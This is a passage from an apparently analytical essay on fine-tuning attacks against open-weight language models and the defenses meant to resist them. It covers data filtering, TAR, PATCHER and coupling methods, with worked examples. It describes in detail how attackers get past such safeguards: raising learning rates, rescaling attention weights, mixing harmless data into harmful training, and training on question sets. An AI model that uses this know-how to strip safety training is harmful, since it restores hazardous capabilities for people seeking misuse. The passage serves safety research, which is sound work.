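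Another part of the premise is that re-exposing the knowledge takes little effort. A defense might leave the knowledge in place and try to make every fine-tuning run slow. According to the fourth premise, this cannot be done in general. But even if that premise is false and such a defense works perfectly, an attacker who can reach the knowledge through a training-free attack, by editing activations or weights directly, doesn't need to fine-tune. Slow training is therefore at most part of a durable defense for models that retain the knowledge.

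## Does leaving the knowledge out solve the problem?

The evidence for the retention premise comes from models that learned dangerous material before anyone tried to hide or delete it. A developer could instead remove the material from the training data before pre-training. An attacker would then have nothing to re-expose and would have to teach the model the subject from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pre-training some language models on ordinary data and others on data without dangerous biology, then attacking them all. The filtered models withstood about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. In 2026, two studies attacked the same models in other ways, and accuracy on the WMDP-Bio benchmark rose within a few hundred steps. Any judgment of how durable filtering is depends on how one reconciles these results.

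### Filtering 410 million documents

The main phase of pre-training used about 410 million web documents, far too many for people to read, so O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages. The first stage checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. To make the list, a language model extracted candidate terms from about 15,000 biology papers that the makers of WMDP had collected, and the researchers kept those that were fairly specific to such papers. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. The rest went to the second stage, a small language model fine-tuned on some 198,000 labeled documents to estimate whether a text contains dangerous material. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

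The list is crude and includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". On a labeled collection that included ordinary web text, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. O'Brien and colleagues preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous text, so their strong filter uses the list alone and removes 8.4% of the web documents. Their weak filter differs only in a short final phase of pre-training with more scientific text, where the second filtering stage keeps about half of the flagged documents.

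The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little text for the filtered models to reach that total. None of the models is strong for its size, because the researchers stopped training as soon as the unfiltered one could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that many WMDP-Bio answers can be guessed from the options alone. Always picking the longest option gets 46% right. Three other language models that saw only the options all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report results separately for the remaining 868 questions.

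| WMDP-Bio questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 that models can answer without the question | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

The researchers also made a cloze version, which leaves the four options out of the prompt and measures which one the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The model can't compare the options, which rules out many test-taking tricks. The filtered models scored at chance on this version. Filtering caused no clear loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

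### Resistance to 10,000 steps

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on all 24,453 biology papers twice over. This came to 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two processors. They ran the attack four times, twice training all the weights and twice training only a small set of added ones. The filtered models kept their resistance to the end. According to O'Brien and colleagues, they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after pre-training had.

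A second experiment comes closer to testing the retention premise. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contain none of the dangerous material. For comparison, they also trained unfiltered models with circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activations when a dangerous topic comes up. The Wikipedia training quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. The unlearned models of Łucki and colleagues had failed this test.

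O'Brien and colleagues also tried to supplement filtering by teaching the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the papers with wrong facts and mixed the results into the last phase of pre-training. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests, which shouldn't happen if the scores reflect only correct knowledge. The researchers suspect that training on biology-related text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. A rising WMDP-Bio score in the later attacks therefore isn't always a sign that knowledge is returning.

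### What a filter can't reach

Filtering controls what a model has memorized, but an attacker can also put information in the prompt. To measure how much this helps, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a hard multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, with the answer contained in the abstract. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the models fail even with the abstract, but fine-tuning them first removed that protection. No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and added information in the prompt together.

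How serious this is depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document for the model could also read it themselves, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact in an abstract, but it is less convincing when the attacker has many papers and can't understand them. Language models are good at explaining and combining technical texts, and a filtered model keeps most of its general ability to do that.

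Filtering also does little about harms that need no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. After fine-tuning for five passes over 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. It was much more vulnerable to prompts that contain examples of harmful answers. The researchers suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so filtering can remove them, while insulting someone or going along with a bad request requires no particular facts. They offer this as a hypothesis, and experiments on two models this small can't settle it.

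Even for knowledge, someone has to decide what counts as dangerous. A study of how a virus adapts to a new host is useful both to people who make vaccines and to people who want to make the virus more dangerous, and no property of the text separates the two uses. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the question by targeting whatever WMDP-Bio covers. Biology may even be a favorable case for filtering, since much of the worrying material is in specialist papers with a distinctive vocabulary. Attacking computer systems, by contrast, draws on the same programming knowledge as defending them, so a filter strict enough to remove it would probably produce a model that nobody would want to use for programming.

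Knowledge localization is a way to cope with imperfect labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) proposes a version in which the developer sets aside some of the model's weights before training, lets documents labeled as dangerous change only those weights, and deletes the weights afterward. This is meant to also remove most of the effect of dangerous documents that the labeling missed, which under ordinary filtering can affect all the weights. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues did not include the method in their 2026 attacks because no public model used it. Since deletion aims to leave a model much like a filtered one, it raises the same question of how fast the model can learn the missing knowledge.

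### Past 60% in about 126 steps

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues included the strongly filtered model in the same comparison of learning rates that exposed TAR's weakness. The filtered model started at 40.8% on their WMDP-Bio test questions. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 510 steps raised its accuracy only to 47.6%. At three times that rate, it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps. TAR and the unlearned models took between 20 and 66 steps at this higher rate, so the filtered model still resisted longest, but for far fewer than 10,000 steps.

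The two attacks differ in almost every respect.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati, Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack data | 24,453 biology papers | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions with answers |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Several, up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Maximum length | About 10,000 steps | 510 steps |
| Test | WMDP-Bio without the 405 easy questions, and the cloze version | 255 other WMDP-Bio questions, multiple choice |
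| Outcome | Resistance throughout | Above 60% after about 126 steps |

The attack data is the most important difference. The second attack used six questions per step, so the model passed the threshold after training on only about 750 questions, once each. A question and its answer state a relevant fact in a few dozen words. A paper may contain the same fact, but most of the training goes into predicting the text around it, such as the methods and acknowledgments.

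Still, 750 questions can contain the answers to 255 others only if the questions overlap, and some probably do. Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions before using WMDP to test unlearning, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues don't mention doing so.

The 60% threshold is also suspiciously high for a model that is only recovering the knowledge that filtering removed. The unfiltered model, which was trained on all the papers, scored 52.8% on the full test. If a filtered model scores above 60%, its further training must have taught it something that training on the papers did not.

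One possible explanation is familiarity with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions from a general test, after removing those with blocked terms. Accuracy on the 868 harder WMDP-Bio questions rose by about two percentage points in both the weakly filtered and unfiltered models, so familiarity with the format explains very little by itself.

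Patterns particular to WMDP-Bio could explain more, because general questions wouldn't teach them. Suppose that the attack taught the strongly filtered model to answer all 405 of the easy questions and nothing else, so that it stayed at 34.7% on the others. Its accuracy on the full test would be

(405 × 1 + 868 × 0.347) / 1,273 ≈ 0.55

Tricks could therefore account for most, but not all, of the rise from 41% to 62%. The rest may come from overlap between questions, subtler tricks, or real biology that the model learned quickly because it already knew the basics. Running the same attack and scoring it on the cloze version would help separate these explanations, but the 2026 attacks on filtered models used only multiple choice.

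The reason matters for whether the attacked model could help with a weapon, but it doesn't change the model's robust recovery time. That time is at most about 126 steps by the measure Rosati, Zeng and colleagues chose.

### Why having no information doesn't make learning slow

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that leaving out dangerous knowledge ensures resistance to fine-tuning attacks. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed that no useful guarantee of slow recovery can be based only on how much information about the dangerous task the released model contains, even if it contains none.

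Their proof uses a model with a single weight a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the model's output is aX, and the right answer is X. The developer releases the model with a = 0. Its output is then 0 whatever the input is, so nobody could use the output to guess the right answer any better than by tossing a coin. In terms of mutual information,

I(right answer; output) = 0

The weight also need not contain any information about the dangerous data. If the developer started training with a = 0 and filtered out every example that would have changed it, the weight is independent of those examples, so their mutual information is also zero. The model then lacks the knowledge in both senses.

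The attacker now trains it on an example of the task. The loss is half the squared error:

L(a) = ½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²X² = ½(a − 1)²

The last step holds because X² is 1 for both inputs. The earlier toy model had the same loss. Its gradient at a = 0 is −1, so a learning rate of 1 gives

a₁ = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

After one step, the output is X, the loss is zero, and the attack is complete. A second weight, trained only on safe data, can provide all the model's useful capabilities, and the attack doesn't change it. The attacker therefore gets a model that is both harmful and capable. A certificate that every model lacking the harmful knowledge has a recovery time of at least two steps, let alone 100, would be false for this model.

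Mutual information measures what someone can learn from the released model's output, but the speed of fine-tuning depends on the gradient, which measures how that output would change if the weights changed. In this model, a small change to the parameter *a* has a large effect in exactly the right direction because the input already contains the feature that the task needs.

A slightly larger model shows that the same ignorance can also go with no learning at all. Let the output be abX, with two weights. With a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, and one step at a learning rate of 1 changes a to 1 and solves the task. With both weights at 0, the output is again always 0, but now each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, so both gradients are 0 and gradient descent never moves. Recovery takes one step in the first case and forever in the second. (An attacker could escape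 the second case by setting b to 1 by hand.)

Two models can also contain the same information about dangerous data but differ in how quickly an attacker can fine-tune them. Suppose a developer trains the weight a on one dangerous example, labeled +1 or −1, and three safe examples labeled 0, with a learning rate of 0.5. Each safe example halves the weight. If the dangerous example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the weight ends at 0.0625 or −0.0625. The sign reveals the dangerous label in both cases, so the information is the same. But an attacker who fine-tunes on the dangerous example at a learning rate of 0.1 needs 5 steps to bring the loss down to 0.05 if that example came last, and 11 if it came first.

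Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also tried this on real networks. In one experiment, they trained extra layers on top of Pythia-160M, a small language model, to sort news stories into four categories. They then set one of those layers to zero, so that the output was the same for every story, and varied the scale of the numbers feeding into it. At full scale, retraining that layer typically took one step to reach 70% accuracy. At a fiftieth of the scale, it took about 306 steps. The output at release was identical at both scales, and raising the learning rate would have removed the difference. Because the layers around the zeroed one had already learned the task, the experiment is closer to unlearning than to filtering.

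Another of their experiments better approximates filtering. It used BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, and two news categories. A pre-trained copy that had never trained on the news data learned to tell the categories apart in about 75 steps, while a copy with random weights hadn't learned to after 1,000. Neither had trained on the task before, but general pre-training had prepared the first copy for it. A third copy, which had learned the categories and then gone through unlearning, took about 252 steps, longer than the first. The comparison between those two is not quite fair, since they also differed in what else they could do.

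Filtered language models are in a similar position to the pre-trained copy. Their training data contains no virology papers, but it includes plenty of English, chemistry and school biology, which is a large part of what a student of virology needs. The theorem does not determine whether this makes relearning take 100 steps or 100,000, so that has to be tested empirically. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say that their result limits what one can certify from information alone, and that filtering may still slow an attack in practice.

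### Rescaling the filtered model

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues' most striking experiment concerns the Deep Ignorance models themselves. A language model's attention heads compute how strongly each token should draw on each of the others. A head does this by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key, each of which comes from its own set of weights. Multiplying all the query weights by a number α and dividing all the key weights by α leaves the product unchanged, along with every output of the model. They call this rescaling, and it takes a single pass over the weights, with no training or data.

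Under plain gradient descent, the rescaled model's query weights train as if their learning rate were divided by α², and its key weights as if theirs were multiplied by α². With α = 8, the factor is 64. An attacker can try several values and keep the one that works best.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained the unfiltered and the strongly filtered model for one pass (293 steps) over 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions, then tested them on 100 others. They ran each version three times, with the questions in a different order each time. The table gives averages, except in the last column, which gives the median number of steps it took for accuracy on the training questions to first reach 60%.

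| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling brought the filtered model level with the unfiltered one on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous papers. In their introduction, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues therefore conclude that the gains in resistance O'Brien and colleagues found are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model", and that this kind of pre-training may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. Their discussion section is rightly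 more cautious.

Accuracy on the training questions doesn't show whether the knowledge returned, because the attacker supplied those answers. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model reached 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%. Rescaling closed about nine points of a gap of nearly fifteen. The remaining six points might be real or noise, because a single accuracy score on 100 questions has a sampling error of about five points, and running the attack three times on the same questions doesn't reduce that error by much.

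The comparison is also uneven, because Rosati, Carbo and colleagues ran the filtered model at a scaling that sped up fine-tuning, but ran the unfiltered model only as released and at a scaling that slowed it down. Their own theory implies that if an attacker can easily rescale a model, its resistance should be measured at the scaling where fine-tuning is fastest. The effect of filtering is then the difference between the two models when each is at its fastest. The unfiltered model may already be close to its fastest at α = 1, or it may have another scaling at which it again fine-tunes faster than the filtered model, but these four rows aren't enough to tell.

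The slowed-down version of the unfiltered model shows that a comparison between two models under one fixed attack can favor either one for reasons unrelated to the knowledge they contain. This is a fair criticism of such comparisons in general, including many in the unlearning literature. The slowed-down model isn't a defense, because an attacker who received it would undo the scaling.

This result doesn't show that rescaling explains the original study's finding. The α² rule holds for plain gradient descent, which Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used throughout, but other optimizers adjust the step size for each weight, so they respond differently to rescaling. The attack in this experiment also used questions and ran for 293 steps, whereas the attack that the filtered models withstood used papers and ran for about 10,000. The experiment didn't test whether rescaling would have made that longer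 attack succeed.

The rows for the models as released may be stronger evidence against filtering than the rescaled ones. The researchers checked accuracy every 25 steps, so the difference between 125 and 150 steps is a single check. Even without rescaling, when the attacker had a thousand good questions with answers, filtering hardly delayed the model in learning most of them. Filtering did help on questions that the attacker didn't supply.

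### What the attacker has to bring

That pattern suggests that an attacker has to supply the facts missing from a well-filtered model. In the one-weight example, the attack takes one step, but the attacker has to know the right answer for at least one input. If the weights hold no information about a set of facts, and nobody could work those facts out from the information the weights do hold, then neither training on other material nor editing the activations will produce them.

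Filtering may add little to the number of training steps an attacker needs but a good deal to the cost of the data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much, and they expect data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a comparable fine-tuning dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need substantial help from experts. Material on real weapons should be harder to assemble than WMDP's deliberately harmless substitutes.

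There are reasons to discount this estimate. The papers in the main attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so an attacker would have to select them but not write them. The 2026 attacks needed only about a thousand short questions, and if that is enough, the expense of a large collection doesn't matter. But writing a thousand correct questions about a dangerous subject requires someone who already understands it, and that person has less use for the model. Attackers who know less would gain more from a capable model, but they are also less able to tell good training data from bad.

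The retention premise is therefore literally false for a well-filtered model. But the argument against durable defense still holds without it if some attack takes little effort. Teaching a model missing knowledge can take as little effort as re-exposing knowledge it retained, when the attacker has the right examples and the model has the right background. Filtering is also available only to developers who pre-train their own models and can identify dangerous documents in advance.

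## Preparing for attacks that are chosen after release

An attacker who faces a well-filtered model needs good data, and can look for it after studying the model. Under the free-choice premise, the attacker can also leave every other decision until then. Under the coverage premise, the developer can no longer respond at that point. Together, the two premises describe a two-move game in which the developer releases a model and the attacker then chooses an attack.

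### Maximizing a minimum

The developer moves first and releases weights θ from the set Θ of weights that make a useful model. The attacker studies θ and picks an attack A from the family 𝔄 of attacks they could run. Let C(θ; A) be the recovery cost, and count it as infinite if the attack never produces a harmful and still capable model. Since the attacker will pick the cheapest attack, the developer should look for the weights that achieve

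max over θ in Θ of [ min over A in 𝔄 of C(θ; A) ]

A defense that is durable against a budget B exists if this value is greater than B.

The order of moves can matter a great deal. Suppose the developer has two models to choose from and the attacker has two attacks, with these invented costs in steps:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model S | 5,000 | 30 |
| Model T | 30 | 5,000 |

If the attacker had to commit first, the developer could always answer with the model that takes 5,000 steps to break. Because the developer commits first, the attacker never needs more than 30. In general,

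max over θ [ min over A of C ] ≤ min over A [ max over θ of C ]

and the gap between the two sides is what the attacker gains by moving second. In some games, a player who has to commit first can limit the damage by choosing at random. That doesn't help here, because the attacker sees the weights before replying.

But the gap would be zero if the developer found a third model on which both attacks take 6,000 steps. The order of moves doesn't determine whether such a model exists.

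Developers can't compute the inner minimum, because 𝔄 contains every dataset, objective and schedule an attacker might try. The number of steps an attacker needs for recovery is also hard to train on, because it has no useful gradient. Defenses that simulate attacks therefore optimize something easier, usually a loss measured after a fixed number of simulated steps and averaged over a list of attacks.

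Such a list can easily miss the attack that matters. If one attack in a hundred is fast, there is about a 77% chance (0.99²⁶) that 26 attacks drawn at random include no fast one. Drawing more attacks reduces this risk, but only for the kinds of attack on the list. An attacker searching at random would also need about a hundred tries on average, which could make the attack a hundred times as much work. But attackers who have read the developer's paper can start with the settings it didn't cover.

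### Four ways to represent a future attacker

Zloczower and colleagues sorted their fifteen defenses into four templates according to how each one represents the attacker in its training loss. All four start from an alignment loss that keeps the released model safe and useful:

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

L_s is high when the model fails to refuse harmful requests, and L_c is the capability loss. In the formulas below, Lₕ is again the harmful loss, D_h is a set of harmful examples, and α, β and λ weight the terms. The developer always tries to minimize the total.

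**Stability under bounded changes.** The developer looks for the small change δ, within some allowed set Δ, that does the most damage to the model's alignment, and trains the model to behave well in spite of it:

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ)

Vaccine (2024) trains a model to refuse while disturbing its internal activations in this way. Other methods disturb the weights. Because the formula uses the worst case rather than an average, a perfect solution would protect against every attack that stays inside Δ, including attacks nobody has thought of. In practice, training only estimates the worst δ, and attackers can leave Δ. If Δ contains all weight changes up to a distance r, and each attack step moves the weights by at most s, the attacker needs at least r/s steps to leave Δ, but the attacker controls s through the learning rate.

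**Removal of harmful features.** Here the developer tries to leave the attacker's gradient with nothing useful to work on:

L_align(θ) − β Lₕ(θ) + α R_purge(θ; D_h)

The second term rewards a high harmful loss. The third penalizes useful structure in the activations that harmful text produces. RepNoise (2024), for example, pushes those activations toward random noise. The one-weight model of Rosati, Carbo and colleagues suggests that removing this structure may not be enough, because the model learned the task in a single gradient step even though its output had carried no information about the right answer.

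**Simulated attacks.** The developer runs a short attack during training and penalizes the result:

L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

The choice of R determines the defense's goal. Booster (2025) simulates one harmful step and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss, so that harmful training makes little progress. CTRAP (2026) also simulates one harmful step, but then trains the altered model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. The aim is for real harmful training to make the model useless.

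Henderson and colleagues introduced the phrase "self-destructing models" in 2023 for an early method of this kind. Their method simulates several steps of fine-tuning on a harmful task and trains the starting weights so that those steps fail. Despite the name, it doesn't try to destroy the model's general ability. Zloczower and colleagues therefore class it with the twelve methods that mainly try to block harmful learning, and reserve "self-destruction" for the three that mainly try to make harmful learning ruin the model.

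**Coupling.** The developer links harmful learning to a loss of general ability without simulating an attack:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

SEAM is one of the defenses that Kuo and colleagues broke without fine-tuning. It trains the model so that the gradient of the harmful loss, gₕ, points away from g_c, the gradient of the capability loss on a set of ordinary tasks, D_c. A small gradient descent step on the harmful loss, with learning rate η, changes the capability loss by about −η g_c · gₕ. This change is positive when the gradients point in opposing directions, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it becomes more harmful.

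An attacker can respond by training on harmful and ordinary data together. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of its harmful loss and capability loss are gₕ = (1, 0) and g_c = (−0.8, 0.6). A step on harmful data alone lowers harmful loss by 0.8η / 0.8 = η and raises capability loss by 0.8η. If the attacker adds ordinary data, the combined gradient is (0.2, 0.6), and a step lowers both losses by 0.2η. Harmful loss falls one-fifth as fast at the same learning rate, but the model keeps its abilities. Small steps can't lower both losses if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but it would be difficult to keep them opposed while the attacker is changing billions of weights.

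Nothing enforces any of these protections after release, so Zloczower and colleagues predict that continued training will eventually move the model out of the protected region. The prediction is plausible but leaves open how long this takes. A defense could hold far beyond the conditions its developer trained it for, and that would be enough if leaving the protected region required more resources than the attacker has.

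### Crossing a flat stretch

Zloczower and colleagues suggest that some of these defenses, though not all, may work by making the harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights. The gradient there is tiny, so training makes little progress.

Consider a model with a single weight w, released at w = 0, where the harmful loss is 6.26. The loss falls with a slope of only 0.01 until w reaches 1. From there it follows the curve 25(w − 1.5)², which drops steeply to zero at w = 1.5. Each step on the flat part moves w by the learning rate times the slope, so the number of steps needed to cross it is

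1 / (learning rate × 0.01)

At a learning rate of 0.01, crossing takes 10,000 steps. At a rate of 1, it takes 100.

The high rate is too high for the steep part, where the next step would move w from 1 to 26. So the attacker switches back to 0.01 at the edge of that part, and four more steps bring the loss below 0.05. The whole attack takes 104 steps, compared with 10,004 steps using the lower rate throughout.

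A developer who tested this model with a 64-step attack at the lower rate would see the loss fall by less than 0.0001. Even at the higher rate, 64 steps would end on the flat stretch, at w = 0.64. Neither test would show that the attack succeeds after 104 steps.

In a real model, a high learning rate can damage the weights that general ability depends on. If every rate above 0.01 ruined the model, and the attacker had no other way to move w faster, the attack would take 10,000 steps. A flat stretch therefore works as a defense only if something else stops the attacker from crossing it quickly. Defenses that try to slow all training aim to do this.

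### TAR and its simulated attacks

TAR was the first serious attempt to make simulated attacks work as a defense for large language models. Tamirisa and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it an ordinary safeguard, which trains the model so that its activations on dangerous text match fixed random patterns. This lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 27%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average. TAR's second phase is meant to make the safeguard survive such attacks.

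That phase has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the method copies the current model and attacks the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning. At several points during the attack, it measures a tamper-resistance loss on dangerous text that the simulated attacker didn't use. In the outer loop, it updates the original model to reduce that loss, discards the attacked copy, and starts again. The biology version used 750 outer updates, or 48,000 simulated attack steps in total.

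In symbols, TAR minimizes

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(A(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over attacks A drawn from the training list. To calculate exactly how the original weights affect the end of a 64-step attack, the developers would have had to trace the effect through every step. TAR takes a shortcut and treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

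The second term protects general ability. For ordinary text x, it is the average of

L_LM(θ; x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, h_θ(x) denotes the model's internal activations, and h₀(x) denotes those activations before the second phase began. The model has to keep predicting ordinary text well while keeping its internal activations much the same.

The choice of L_TR was crucial. Henderson and colleagues' method trained the model to maximize the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss explode during the first few attack steps, but the loss quickly fell again. They instead maximized entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With 128,256 tokens to choose from, entropy can't exceed ln(128,256), or about 11.76, so training doesn't reward the model for making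 the loss explode. Maximizing entropy kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biology version against six kinds of attack, combining three arrangements of data with two learning rates. They tested with 26 attack settings in biology and 24 each in chemistry and computer security, usually with 500 steps. They varied the data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule and batch size, and included attacks that train only a small set of added weights (LoRA). They ran each attack three times. The table compares TAR with RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper. General ability is accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the dangerous one.

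| WMDP subject | Undefended accuracy | RMU: before → after attacks | TAR: before → after attacks | General ability: undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Resistance to 500 steps was striking in 2024 because TAR had trained against only 64. In one test, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, meaning the model typically gave the right next token a probability below one in a thousand. Among simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer ones also produced longer resistance. The biology version could still be customized for harmless uses. Fine-tuning it on economics raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only from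 28.1% to 30.1%.

The results for refusals were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time with the TAR version and 72.5% with the ordinary model. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR version was less safe than the ordinary model, with harmful requests succeeding 31.4% of the time rather than 14.7%.

The post-attack accuracies in the table are averages, which can hide a few successful attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR's resistance was uneven against LoRA attacks and some learning rates it hadn't trained against, and concluded that the method was sensitive to the choice of simulated attacks.

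The researchers had seen this sensitivity during development. Attacks that combined harmless and dangerous data broke an earlier version, reaching 58.7% accuracy on average. Adding a 64-step attack of this kind to the training list lowered that average to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. This supports the researchers' conclusion that they could patch individual weaknesses, but they could patch this one only because they found it before release.

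Two mistakes came to light after the first version of the paper. The data meant to preserve general ability contained a lot of dangerous material, which left the model vulnerable to prompt-based attacks, so the researchers cleaned the data and trained new models. After other researchers questioned the results, they also found that a software library had ignored their random seeds, so the test attacks had presented their data in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. With this error corrected, resistance was still consistent for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the data. The researchers may therefore have needed to prepare the defense for different data orders as well.

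TAR's loss of general ability depended partly on how much weight its training gave to tamper resistance. Cutting that weight to a quarter raised the biology version's score on general questions from 54.7% to 62.5%, but raised its accuracy on dangerous questions after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%. Tamirisa and colleagues noticed that when TAR kept accuracy on dangerous questions low, the attacked model did badly on general questions too. That hurts attackers, but also honest customers whose data includes the kind of biology TAR restricts. The researchers expected attackers to get around TAR eventually and presented it as a supplement to other protections.

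### PATCHER and longer simulations

Developers could simulate longer attacks if short ones are the problem. This takes a lot of compute in TAR, which runs a new attack for every update. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each attack many times.

PATCHER attacks a copy of the model for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ, called the attack vector. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps on

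α L(θ + δ; D_safe) + (1 − α) L(θ; D_safe)

D_safe contains safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to give these answers even when the attack vector is added to its weights, and the second trains it to give them without the vector. With α = 0.5, the two terms count equally. Setting α to 1 made training unstable and could leave the model incoherent.

PATCHER computes a new attack vector after every 1,000 defense steps and repeats this cycle 15 times, so it needs 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 defense steps. Running a new 300-step attack before every defense step would have taken 4.5 million attack steps.

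The paper's theory explains why longer simulations should help. Ideally, the defender would follow the gradient that best prepares the model for the real attack. PATCHER follows an approximation, and for small learning rates the relative error is at most about

η [ M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train) ]

T_test is the length of the real attack, and T_train is the length of the simulated attack, which must not be longer than the real one. M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. When the two attacks have the same length, the second part of the bound is zero but the first part remains. A separate result shows that reusing the attack vector adds only a term proportional to η².

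Both results assume that the real attacker uses plain gradient descent with the developer's own harmful data and learning rate. This assumption contradicts the free-choice premise. The theory therefore supports preparing for a longer version of a known attack, but it doesn't address different attacks.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, either ordinary safety training or PATCHER. They then fine-tuned each version for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 math problems. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 56.0% with ordinary safety training and 18.2% with PATCHER. PATCHER also lowered the rate from 38.8% to 18.1% on a second set and from 58.6% to 26.5% on a third.

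The size of the improvement depends on which language model judges the answers. The researchers used Qwen3-Max to decide which answers were harmful, then repeated the comparison with four other models. On average across the three sets of requests, PATCHER still did better under each of them, but the relative reduction in the attack success rate was only about 22% to 27%. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, the rate fell from 21.6% to 16.9%.

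Resistance improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, then leveled off. The researchers suspect that a long simulated attack becomes less like a real one when the two use different data. Their own tests fit this explanation. When the attack used harmful examples from a different collection, Toxic-DPO, its success rate on AdvBench was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% with ordinary safety training.

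They also tested attackers who knew about PATCHER and changed their methods. The table gives the average success rate over the three sets of requests, again with Qwen3-Max as the judge.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Five times the learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Ten times the learning rate | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| Another optimizer (RMSProp) | 55.7% | 44.9% |
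| Another optimizer (Muon) | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| A preference loss (DPO), then ordinary fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| LoRA at five times the learning rate | 67.5% | 61.0% |

PATCHER usually helps, but an attacker can choose the settings that work best against it. A higher learning rate triples the attack success rate from the main experiment, to 64.4%, and requires nothing extra. The PATCHER paper acknowledges this weakness and proposes adding more learning rates, optimizers and losses to the simulated attacks. As with TAR, that should help against the attacks that are added.

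The main experiment may also overstate the defense's strength because four fifths of the attack data was harmless math. An attacker using a hosted fine-tuning service might include harmless data to avoid detection, but one who holds the weights has no such reason. PATCHER also resisted attacks less well as the attack dataset grew.

### Why published ciphers last

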